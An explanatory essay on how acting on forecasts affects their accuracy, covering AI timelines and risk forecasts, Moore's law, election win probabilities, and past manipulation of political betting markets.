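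Uncertainty about a single official's threshold has a similar effect. Suppose the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. After a forecast of 47.5%, the chance of action is 37.5%, so the forecaster should expect a risk of 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 70%, which is 47.5%. Oesterheld and colleagues use this kind of averaging to include any unknown influence in the response function. The resulting forecast is honest but fragile. The response function has a slope of −3 between 40% and 60%, so trial and error would overshoot. Officials who know their own threshold would also know that the real risk is either 10% or 70%.

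Replying to the blog post's claim that forecasts of catastrophic risks create a paradox, one commenter argued that a forecaster can usually find a correct probability even when people react to the forecast. A forecaster who must instead name a single outcome, such as the winner of an election, may have no correct answer if people set out to falsify it.

Forecasters can also randomise. In the threshold case, a forecaster with many similar questions could publish 49.9% on two-thirds of them and 50% on the rest. The risk would be 70% after the lower figure and 10% after the higher one, so half of the events would happen overall. The forecasts would look perfectly calibrated to anybody who rounds them to whole numbers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always find such randomised predictions efficiently, however abrupt the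 reaction. It also shows that these predictions can be useless, since they may match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation between them. The method needs many observations, so it could not fix a forecast of a single event such as the arrival of AGI.

### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events "turn out to be those of private predictions", which implies that someone who can predict an event in private should also be able to predict it in public. This conclusion is more optimistic than their assumptions allow. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the response function must be continuous and bounded, and that the forecaster must know all of it, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast may therefore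 exist without any forecaster finding it.

Misjudging credibility alone can cause a sizeable error. In the power-grid example, suppose that only half of the people who could prepare take the forecast seriously. The response function becomes q = 0.6 − 0.25p, and the fixed point moves from 40% to 48%. If the forecaster overestimates their influence and publishes 40%, the true chance is 50%. A forecaster with a growing reputation would have to keep adjusting the number even if nothing about the grid had changed.

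When a forecast is a date, every possible forecast can turn out wrong, because dates have no upper limit. Suppose that publishing any AGI date prompts enough caution to delay AGI until one year after that date. This reaction is smooth, but a forecast of 2030 leads to AGI in 2031, a forecast of 2031 leads to AGI in 2032, and no date is ever correct. A forecast of the probability that AGI will arrive before 2031 must lie between 0 and 100%, so a smooth reaction guarantees a fixed point, which is a probability that is still correct after people react to it.

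Later economists disagreed about how often correct public forecasts exist. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that a self-defeating public prediction usually has at least one correct alternative. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. The guarantee that a correct forecast exists when people react smoothly to a single probability therefore does not automatically extend to forecasts that must be right in every state of a complicated economy.

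### Forecasts that make themselves true

The reaction to a self-fulfilling forecast can hide the forecaster's mistake. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this case as a drift of the true probability towards the published one. Suppose an AI company has a 20% chance of reaching some milestone within two years but publishes 60%, and the forecast attracts enough money to move the true chance halfway, to 40%. The reaction improves the expected Brier score from 0.32 to 0.28, so the forecaster looks better than they deserve to. A forecast of 20% would still have been correct, because a forecast equal to the underlying chance causes no drift.

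Stronger feedback can create several correct forecasts for the same event. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run and its readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes p, the actual probability of a run becomes q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so the forecast is correct at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper starts at 50% and keeps updating its forecast to the resulting probability, the forecast falls to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the forecast rises to 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so a newspaper that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, even though it makes a run much less likely.

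Palacio-Vera connects these cases to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be crowded, while "trackers" copy what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, outcomes settle down, and correct public forecasts are possible even if the forecaster does not know how widely people believe them. If nearly everybody is a tracker, a fully believed forecast can come true even though no correct private forecast was possible. The main obstacle to a correct public forecast is then the forecaster's credibility.

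### When officials act on a market price

Officials can act on market prices as well as published forecasts, but traders complicate this by trying to anticipate what the officials will do. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) models a regulator who uses a bank's share price to decide whether to intervene. Traders know the bank's true condition, while the regulator has only the price and a rough estimate. Intervening makes the bank more valuable but is costly for the regulator, who therefore wants to do it only when the bank is weak.

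Suppose the regulator wants to help any bank whose shares would be worth less than $50 without help, and help adds $20 a share. Traders who expect a rescue will pay $65 for shares that would be worth $45 without one. Shares in a healthy bank, worth $65 without help, also trade at $65. The regulator can't tell from the price which kind of bank it is, because the price includes the traders' guess about the regulator's decision. If the regulator does nothing at $65, the weak bank's shares are worth only $45, and if it steps in, the healthy bank's shares are worth $85, so the price is wrong for one of the banks either way. If the regulator has no other information, the market has no consistent price for these banks. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some banks.

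The problem arises only if the action raises the value of the traded asset and the regulator's own information is poor compared with the size of that effect. If intervention would lower the value, as when a regulator sells off a bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors, weak banks always have lower prices than strong ones, so the regulator can tell them apart by price. In the example, a regulator whose estimate is always within $10 of the truth can tell a $45 bank from a $65 one, and can then use the price to work out the exact value. With less accurate information, the regulator cannot always do what it wants. In the full model, when its information is moderately accurate, the regulator may intervene too often if it watches share prices, or too rarely if it watches the price of debt.

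The main remedy is therefore for the regulator to get better information itself, which goes against the hope that markets could replace supervision. Watching share and debt prices together, or publishing the regulator's estimate before trading starts, eliminates the mistakes in the middle range but does not help a regulator who knows very little. Committing in advance to act at a certain price also does not let the regulator intervene exactly when it wants to. A second market solves the problem however poor the regulator's information is, provided that outsiders can observe and verify the intervention. In this market, traders buy a contract that pays out if the regulator steps in. A $65 share price then means a weak bank if the contract trades near $1, and a healthy bank if it trades near zero.

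Traders may also keep their information to themselves. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009, early draft) shows that a government that learns from prices can weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. For example, a speculator who bets against a weak bank may push the price down, prompt a rescue, and so lose money on the bet.

The same problem would affect a prediction market on AI risk. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI-assisted attack blacks out part of the grid. Regulators want to intervene if the risk would otherwise be above 50%, and intervening cuts the risk by 50 percentage points. A price of 30 cents then fits both a 30% risk that nobody plans to reduce and an 80% risk that regulators are about to reduce. To tell these apart, regulators would need their own estimate, accurate to within 25 points. A contract on whether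 regulators will intervene would help if they did so through a public order or a new law, but much less if they made private requests to AI companies.

### AI timelines and AI risk

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive fit the assumption of a smooth reaction fairly well. Thousands of investors, engineers and companies respond to them in small ways, with no obvious date at which everyone changes course. Some reactions also oppose each other, since investors who expect AGI soon put in more money, while campaigners who expect it soon push for a slowdown. No study has measured the slope of the combined response. It is probably shallow, because AI companies also respond to revenue, rivals and what the latest models can do, and because it is hard to find official decisions that a forecast changed. If the slope is shallow, reactions will add little to the error of a timeline forecast, and mistakes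 about the technology will matter much more. The most likely exception is a self-fulfilling forecast, where predicting an early date attracts investment that speeds up AGI. This could make the forecast look better judged than it was.

A government-ordered pause would be a large exception. One or two governments would make this yes-or-no decision, so the response function could drop steeply once a forecast convinced them. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it leaves out this reaction and doesn't estimate how likely a slowdown is.

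Forecasts of AI risk fit the self-defeating cases better. Companies and governments try to lower the risk when a forecast is high, and they can relax when it is low. A few decision-makers control some of the strongest measures, such as withdrawing a dangerous model, so a small change in the forecast may trigger a large reaction. The forecaster's uncertainty about when they would act restores a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the risk the forecaster expects after people react to it. But the expected reaction can be so steep near that point that it is easy to miss. The condition that causes trouble in Bond and colleagues' model is plausible here too, because regulators have little reliable information of their own about AI risks. The model's assumption that traders know the true danger is much less plausible, which would make the price less useful even before anyone acted on it.

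The blog post on catastrophic risks suggests that some of the wide disagreement among experts about AI risk comes from unstated assumptions about how people will respond. One expert may give the risk if nobody does anything more, while another allows for regulation and safety research, and both may be right about their own question. The post mentions the philosopher Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how society will adapt. A forecaster with this bias publishes a number like the private 60% in the power-grid example, and the more seriously people take the warning, the more that number overstates the risk.

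For both kinds of forecast, it is hard to assume that the forecaster knows the response function. Trial and error works in machine learning because a bank can see how thousands of loans turn out after each version of its model. AGI will arrive only once, and until then forecasters can observe only the reactions, such as new laws and bigger budgets, and guess how they affect the date. Forecasters have a better chance to learn from harms that recur. If AI-assisted attacks on hospitals happen every month, a platform could compare what follows high and low forecasts and estimate the slope of the response function, although it would have to separate the effect of the forecast from the danger that prompted it.

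## Has acting on forecasts made them less accurate in practice?

Researchers can sometimes study how people reacted to a forecast, and the best evidence comes from outside AI. Chipmakers spent decades trying to keep up with Moore's law, a forecast of how quickly chips would improve, and voters can now read a candidate's estimated chance of winning before deciding whether to vote. AI forecasts have a shorter record, and so far it is much easier to measure their accuracy than to explain it.

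### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, worked out the number of components per chip that would minimize the cost of each component. From five data points he predicted that this number would double every year for ten years, from about 60 to about 65,000. He was right, and people acting on his forecast probably had little to do with it. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) quotes Moore recalling that even in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his forecasts.

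Moore's law came to influence the industry later. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview with Scientific American, Moore said the trend had shown Japanese manufacturers where the industry was going, and that the industry now drew up road maps for staying exactly on the curve. Companies knew they would lose out if they fell behind it, so they "put the effort in to make it happen". Intel alone expected to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development that year. Moore said that in this respect the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

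Moore's law may well have become more accurate because companies acted on it. According to Mollick, the early versions lasted only a few years before people modified them, while the version established in the late 1970s, with a doubling about every 26 months, held for almost two decades. Companies planned around the later version but not the earlier ones. However, in those same years the industry settled on a few production methods and two main products, memory chips and microprocessors, which would have made progress steadier even without the law's influence.

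Moore's law also looked accurate because people kept changing it. In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by about 1980. The slowdown came almost at once, because a new type of memory chip that he was counting on turned out to be sensitive to natural radiation. He had the new rate right but overestimated the number of components. The 26-month doubling time became part of the law only after the law was famous. A law that covers both rates is hard to refute, because over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 1,024, while doubling every 26 months multiplies it by about 25.

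Moore had also left the chips of 1965 to 1968 off his graph because he wanted to plot only the most complex chips the industry could sell, and the chips of those years fell short of that limit. In 1977 his business partner Robert Noyce printed the same graph in two widely read magazines without explaining the gap, so it appeared to show nearly twenty years of unbroken progress.

### Win probabilities and voter turnout

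An election forecast could be self-defeating if supporters of a candidate with a 90% chance of winning decide that she can win without their votes. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested this idea in two experiments in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race in which they agreed with one candidate's policies. Some saw her expected share of the vote, some saw her chance of winning, and some saw both. The two numbers came from the same simulated polls, so 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the 55% vote share expected her to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw only the 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

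The second experiment was a game that 1,171 people played for five rounds. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams at random. Before each vote, players saw their team's vote share and its chance of winning, which the researchers had picked at random, then decided whether to pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Players voted less often when the chance of winning was further from 50%. A gap of 20 points lowered voting by 3.4% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 5.1%), and a gap of 40 points lowered it by 6.9% (3.6% to 10.2%). The vote share had no detectable effect.

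Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, when forecasters gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by 0.7. This is the weakest step in their argument, because players in the game stayed at home about as readily when their team was behind as when it was ahead, and a forecast that keeps both sides at home equally doesn't change who wins. The argument therefore depends on Democrats having seen more of the forecasts than Republicans. The websites that published win probabilities had left-leaning audiences, but nobody measured how many of their readers didn't vote.

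The polling analyst Nate Silver objected that the first experiment showed people were underconfident, which would contradict the paper's thesis. He was right that people who saw the 87% forecast underestimated the candidate's chance of winning, which they put at 69.9% on average. But they also overestimated her margin, expecting a landslide.

The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). He found that Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, in a rival paper, agreed with Westwood and colleagues that win probabilities make people's beliefs more extreme, but disagreed about the effect on behaviour. Urminsky replied that his and Shen's four studies of voting intentions, with 854 participants in total, had found no significant effect. The other side replied that 93% of the people in the first experiment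 had said they would vote whatever they saw, which leaves little room for an effect to appear. Gelman wrote "I just don't know" about whether such forecasts could swing an election.

Studies of real elections also disagree, although most of them concern polls and not win probabilities. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed voters different polls before the 2010 elections for US state governors. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was but not whether they voted, and a much larger trial in 2014 also found little effect. By contrast, *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, by Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, found that turnout in Swiss referendums rose sharply just after a poll showed a closer race. *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, by Biggers, Hendry and Huber, also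 found that such messages raised turnout. In *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues showed forecasts to 1,327 people during the 2022 midterm elections. The forecasts slightly raised people's intention to take part, but the study did not test whether they voted.

Even if the effect in the game were just as large in real elections, forecasts would lose little accuracy. Suppose a candidate leads by 51% to 49%, and her true chance of winning is 90% if nobody reads the forecast. A fifth of her supporters and a tenth of her opponent's supporters read it, and 6.9% of those readers stay at home. Her expected lead shrinks from 2 points to about 1.65, and her chance of winning falls to about 85.5%, assuming that errors in the polls follow a bell curve. A published forecast of 90% is therefore about 4.5 points too high. The lost third of a point could decide a state as close as Michigan was,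 but it would barely change a forecaster's average score.

An ordinary modelling mistake can do more damage. Westwood and colleagues cite evidence that the real error in polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report. A forecaster who overlooks this would publish the same 90% when the right figure is about 74%. Westwood and colleagues blame this kind of mistake for the many 2016 forecasts that gave Clinton more than a 90% chance of winning.

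### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Metaculus reviewed its early AI questions after 64 yes-or-no questions had resolved. Its users' combined forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A version that gave more weight to users with good track records scored 0.182. Critics had called the site's record "near chance" based on fewer questions. Metaculus replied with a simulation in which a perfectly calibrated combined forecast still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation supports Metaculus's defense, but it also means that 64 questions are too few to show whether the site's forecasts were well calibrated.

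The users did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "before 2024" and "before 2025". The combined forecast scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated all answers within the allowed range as equally likely.

Other early forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge respectively. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), progress was much faster than they expected, and AI experts had underestimated it even more. Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's 2023 contest.

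The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022, in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, only some of them about AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, were about equally accurate overall. Officials therefore have no simple rule for whom to believe on the long-term questions that remain open.

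In the most detailed recent scoring, the research group Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts for 2025 with what had happened by the end of that year. Most of them worked or studied in AI, and half of the 421 expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The first five rows of the table are benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
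|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
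| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI judged that the forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench. That now looks a little generous, because Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error to 12.6 points. The FrontierMath forecast was also easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. The revenue forecast was much worse. Its starting figure was out of date, but the forecast would have been too low even with the right one, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold over the year and many respondents expected it to double or triple.

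The same people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for the three medians is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

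The forecasters' mistake on Cybench came partly from trying to allow for a reaction. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found that many expected AI companies to hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test, because the scores would bring unwelcome scrutiny. The companies published them anyway. In the terms of the previous section, these respondents guessed the response function wrong. They might have done better by simply extending the trend in scores.

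Researchers can't yet check expert surveys about the distant future against outcomes, so they can only track how the answers change. The thirteen-year shift between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys doesn't prove that either forecast was wrong, since the respondents may have learned something important in between. But the answers were not very stable to begin with. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the same question can shift the median by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the revision.

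These results show little sign that acting on AI forecasts has made them less accurate. Forecasters were already underestimating AI progress in 2021, before officials paid them much attention. If readers had responded to forecasts of rapid progress by slowing AI down, later forecasts should have been too high, yet most of the large errors in the table are too low. *AI 2027* did overestimate progress in 2025, but no government slowed AI development that year, so readers' reactions cannot easily explain its error. It is harder to rule out that forecasts sped up progress, because the table would look much the same if they had.

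### Targets that companies set for themselves

When an AI company announces a target date, it is forecasting something it can bring about. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. That month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal and that its next target was an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

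The first date was right as a forecast. But OpenAI set the target, built the system and decided whether it qualified as an intern. In November, OpenAI estimated that its AI agents had completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Readers will disagree about whether a good intern would do that well, because "intern" has no fixed meaning. Chipmakers faced a stricter test, since anyone could count the transistors on a finished chip.

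A company's announced date also reflects inside information. Moore had the same advantage in 1965, when the last point on his graph was a chip that his employer had not yet released. He thought insiders knew what was coming a year or two before most people. So when a company meets its date, outsiders can't easily tell whether it foresaw the result, worked unusually hard for it or interpreted the goal generously. Suppose a company thinks it has a 50% chance of reaching a milestone on time, and that announcing the date will make it move enough staff and computing power to raise the chance to 80%. An announced forecast of 80% would be honest and well calibrated, but a rival without the same plan would be wrong to conclude that the technology itself had an 80% chance of arriving by that date.

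The risk ratings in Epoch AI's survey had a similar problem. OpenAI set the ratings, and in April 2025 it dropped "persuasion" from its list of risk categories. That left a fourth question, on whether OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating, without an answer. OpenAI may not have been thinking about forecasters when it made that change.

Independent judges would make these targets more useful as forecasts. Before the target date, the company could publish the tasks its system must complete and the success rate it must reach, and an outside group could run the test. The forecast could still come true because of investment, but not because someone interpreted the goal generously. Outside forecasters could also estimate the probability that the company would pass, which would show how much the company's date added to what others already expected.

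### Why the record cannot isolate influence

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts can speed up or slow down AI development, but they support this with Moore's law and offer no measurement for AI. Epoch AI and Metaculus scored forecasts without recording how many people had read or acted on them, so neither review can show how influence affected accuracy. A simple comparison of older and newer forecasts would not show it either, because AI forecasts became more influential while AI progress was speeding up. A forecaster who extends last year's trend will be too low in any year when the trend accelerates, whether or not anyone reads the forecast.

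The questions have also changed. A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.16 on events with a 20% chance and 0.24 on events with a 40% chance. If a platform's average rises from 0.16 to 0.24, its forecasters may have become worse, or its staff may have started asking about less predictable events.

Steinhardt's contests also used professional forecasters, while most of Epoch AI's respondents came through social media and a newsletter about AI, so the results cannot show whether any particular group improved or declined. The questions that have resolved are mostly short-term ones about benchmarks, which few officials act on, rather than the more influential ones about AGI and catastrophe.

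### How to measure the effect

The best evidence would come from an experiment with recurring questions, such as whether attackers will exploit a given type of software flaw within three months. A platform could collect forecasts on several hundred of these questions, send a randomly chosen half to journalists, companies and officials, and keep the rest secret until the questions resolved. Random selection is better than comparing famous questions with obscure ones, even carefully matched ones, because journalists pick dramatic or uncertain questions, and famous questions attract more forecasters, which may improve the forecasts.

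The researchers should compare how often the events happen in the sealed and publicised groups, because Brier scores alone can mislead. Suppose every forecast is 30% and would have been correct if nobody had read it, but publicity prompts precautions that cut the real chance to 20%. About 30% of the events in the sealed group and 20% of those in the publicised group will happen, so the publicised forecasts are badly calibrated. Yet their expected Brier score is 0.17, better than the 0.21 for the sealed ones, because the precautions made the events rarer and so easier to predict.

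To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 30% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 290 questions in each group. Detecting a fall to 25% would take about 1,250 in each group. They should also analyse forecasts of harm and forecasts of progress separately, because publicity may make harms less likely and progress more likely, and the two effects could cancel out in a pooled average.

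If forecasters submit their numbers before the lottery, the experiment measures how strongly readers react. To test whether forecasters can correct for that reaction, the platform could add another set of questions and tell forecasters in advance that it will publicise their forecasts on them. If they correct for it well, they would be about as well calibrated on this set as on the sealed one.

Sealing a forecast may be unethical if it would warn people of serious danger, so the experiment works best for forecasts of moderate, frequent harms. A platform could also publicise every forecast but choose the release date at random, which would delay a warning by a few weeks instead of suppressing it.

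For forecasts that are already public, researchers could borrow the method that Bursztyn and colleagues used in Switzerland. They knew the day each national poll came out and had daily counts of postal votes in Geneva, so they could compare turnout just before and just after each release. Turnout had not been rising before the polls showing a closer race came out, which makes it more likely that those polls caused the increase. Researchers could do the same with a major AI forecast and daily data on investment, hiring or software patching. This would measure how people react to the forecast, which for AI timelines is easier to observe than the final outcome.

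Mistakes in published forecasts can also help show whether forecasts affect behavior, because they change the forecast without changing the facts. On the night of the 2018 midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Westwood and colleagues treat this as evidence that forecasts move markets, but traders could see the same partial counts and may have made the same mistake on their own.

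Researchers could similarly check whether investors or politicians responded to the January 2026 newspaper reports that exaggerated the delay in Kokotajlo's AGI forecast. But he had also moved his forecast later, so the effect of the exaggeration would be hard to isolate. With only one episode, in a month full of other AI news, researchers could detect only a very large reaction.

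## What is the record of attempts to manipulate political betting markets?

People can also make a forecast less accurate on purpose. Price manipulation means trading to move a market's price rather than to profit from knowledge of the outcome. Election markets have the longest record of it because a high price may help a campaign impress donors, keep volunteers working and persuade supporters that voting is worthwhile.

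A manipulator's order looks like an order from a trader who is confident about the result. Researchers can measure how far a price moved and how long it took to return, but they usually have to guess why the trader moved it.

### Wall Street, 1880 to 1944

Before scientific polling, newspapers reported the odds from New York's election betting market almost daily in the last weeks of a campaign. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, collected 3,701 of these prices for presidential, governor's and mayoral races. At the market's peak in 1916, people bet about $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the election campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated New York City politics, reputedly had a special fund for betting.

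Rhode and Strumpf searched the newspapers for accusations of manipulation and found 46. Nineteen were claims that somebody had bet heavily to push the odds away from a candidate's real chances. The other 27 were claims of wash bets, in which two accomplices bet with each other at false odds for publicity, or bluffs, in which somebody offered a bet at false odds and withdrew it when anyone accepted. The wash bets and bluffs had little or no effect on prices.

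The heavy betting coincided with price movements. When newspapers accused Republicans of manipulating a presidential market, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 points that day and returned to its previous range a day later. When they accused Democrats, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points over two days and then fell back sharply. Prices took longer to recover when Rhode and Strumpf included state and city races in their analysis. Five days after an alleged Democratic attack, the price was still above its range from the week before, which suggests that smaller markets were easier to distort.

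All of this evidence rests on accusations. Real news may have moved some of the prices, and the newspapers probably missed anyone who bet patiently enough to avoid notice. Half of the accusations of heavy betting also came within four days of the vote, which left little time for a lasting effect to show.

The odds were nevertheless good forecasts. The favourite for president almost always won, except in 1916, when Woodrow Wilson beat the favourite, Charles Hughes. Democrats had complained during that campaign that money was going to Wall Street to lengthen Wilson's odds, because farmers in upstate New York paid attention to them. If they were right, manipulation affected the odds in the one presidential race that the favourite lost. But the election was extremely close, so Hughes's defeat does not prove the complaint right.

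### Planned trades in Iowa, and the attacks of 2004

One of the two researchers removed the doubt about motive by making the trades personally. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa runs, let people stake up to $500 on elections. During the 2000 presidential campaign, the researcher made 11 trades there, about ten days apart, and chose which party to back from a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index, so the trades carried no information about the election. They totaled $3,116, about 2% of all the money traded. The researcher made them late in the evening, when few people were watching and a false price was most likely to last.

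Prices moved by 4% on average in the first half hour. Half of that change disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. In the second half of the campaign, prices moved by 8% and took a full day to recover, even though the market had grown. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that the newer traders were less experienced and easier to fool.

Iowa ran two linked markets, one on who would win the popular vote and one on each party's share of it. Good news for a candidate should raise both prices. In seven of the trades, the researcher bought or sold in only one market, and the price in the other barely moved, so other traders apparently did not mistake the trades for news. When the researcher traded in both markets at once, as someone with inside information might, the effect lasted about a day.

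The best-known attacks of that period happened on TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin, during the 2004 campaign. On 15 October, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. TradeSports confirmed that one investor's trades caused the fall. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a 13-point fall on 13 September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

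If the October seller had bought the contracts back immediately, the loss would have been more than a tenth of the money invested. Nobody established the seller's motive, though a conservative blogger accused the sellers of trying to help Bush's opponent, John Kerry. Rhode and Strumpf point out that the attack may have succeeded as publicity. It cost about $20,000 and the Wall Street Journal covered it, while a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000.

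Rhode and Strumpf concluded that manipulating political betting markets beyond short periods was difficult and expensive. However, Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel reported evidence of manipulation in two markets on the 1999 Berlin state election. Rhode and Strumpf's own trades also tested only brief attacks, not sustained buying by someone with enough money to continue for months.

### The Romney buyer on Intrade

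A possible case of manipulation occurred in 2012 on Intrade, an Irish exchange where people traded more than $230 million on that year's U.S. presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, obtained the record of every trade, with traders identified only by number. One account bought contracts on Mitt Romney and sold contracts on Barack Obama throughout the campaign. It supplied a third of all the money on Romney in the last two weeks and lost almost $7 million.

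The trader's orders on election day made it hard for Intrade's prices to move. Each contract paid $10 if the candidate won, and Intrade quoted prices as a percentage of that. By mid-afternoon there were offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices between 28 and 30, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above 71 first had to buy everything on offer at or below that price. Obama's price on Intrade hardly changed for hours, while his price on Betfair, a rival British exchange, moved freely and mostly rose as news came in.

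Other traders had a reason to break the wall, since they could buy Obama contracts on Intrade and sell the same bet for more on Betfair. But breaking it at 7:30 p.m. would have taken over $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. The trader spent more than $375,000 over the next 90 minutes to hold the price. The wall disappeared at about 9 p.m., just as the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state still voting, and Obama's price quickly jumped to the Betfair level.

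Rothschild and Sethi considered three explanations:

- **The trader believed in Romney.** This is possible, but Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair. A believer should have bought them there, although Betfair was harder to use from the United States.
- **The trader was insuring other investments.** In 2004, share prices had risen and fallen with Bush's chances, so a bet on the election could offset losses on shares. In 2012 this would have worked badly. When Obama's price fell during a poor debate performance, share prices slipped a little too, the opposite of the pattern in 2004.
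- **The trader wanted Romney to look stronger.** This fits the timing best, because the wall stood until voting ended in the swing states.

They called the evidence inconclusive but thought manipulation was likely. They judged that the trader distorted the price modestly for several days and more heavily in the last few hours. Obama's price had already been 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair for months, a larger gap than the distortion they attributed to the trader. Currency risk, fees and the need to keep money on both exchanges discouraged traders from closing that gap.

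Nobody knows whether any donor or voter changed their mind. Rothschild and Sethi doubt it, because anyone could compare Intrade's prices with Betfair's and people discussed the unusual prices online at the time. The market also forecast the election about as well as sophisticated poll averages. Partisans on both sides may have partly offset each other, since 87% of traders never switched sides.

### Polymarket in 2024

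In September 2024, some traders tried to move Polymarket's main presidential price to win a smaller bet. Sethi, writing the next day, described a side market on which candidate would be the favourite on Polymarket that Friday. Each contract paid a dollar if Kamala Harris's price was higher than Donald Trump's for most of the three hours from noon. The contracts cost about three cents that morning. One trader bought around 140,000 of them for a little over $11,000 and would have made a profit of about $130,000 if Harris had led.

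A group then bet heavily on Harris in the main market, and one member staked about $2.5 million. The plan failed because Harris did not lead for long enough. The group lost only a few thousand dollars, however, because its members could sell most of their holdings for nearly what they had paid. An attempt at manipulation can therefore cost much less than the amount staked. Side markets of this kind create a financial motive for manipulation that has nothing to do with politics. Sethi saw no legitimate purpose in them and wanted Polymarket to stop offering them.

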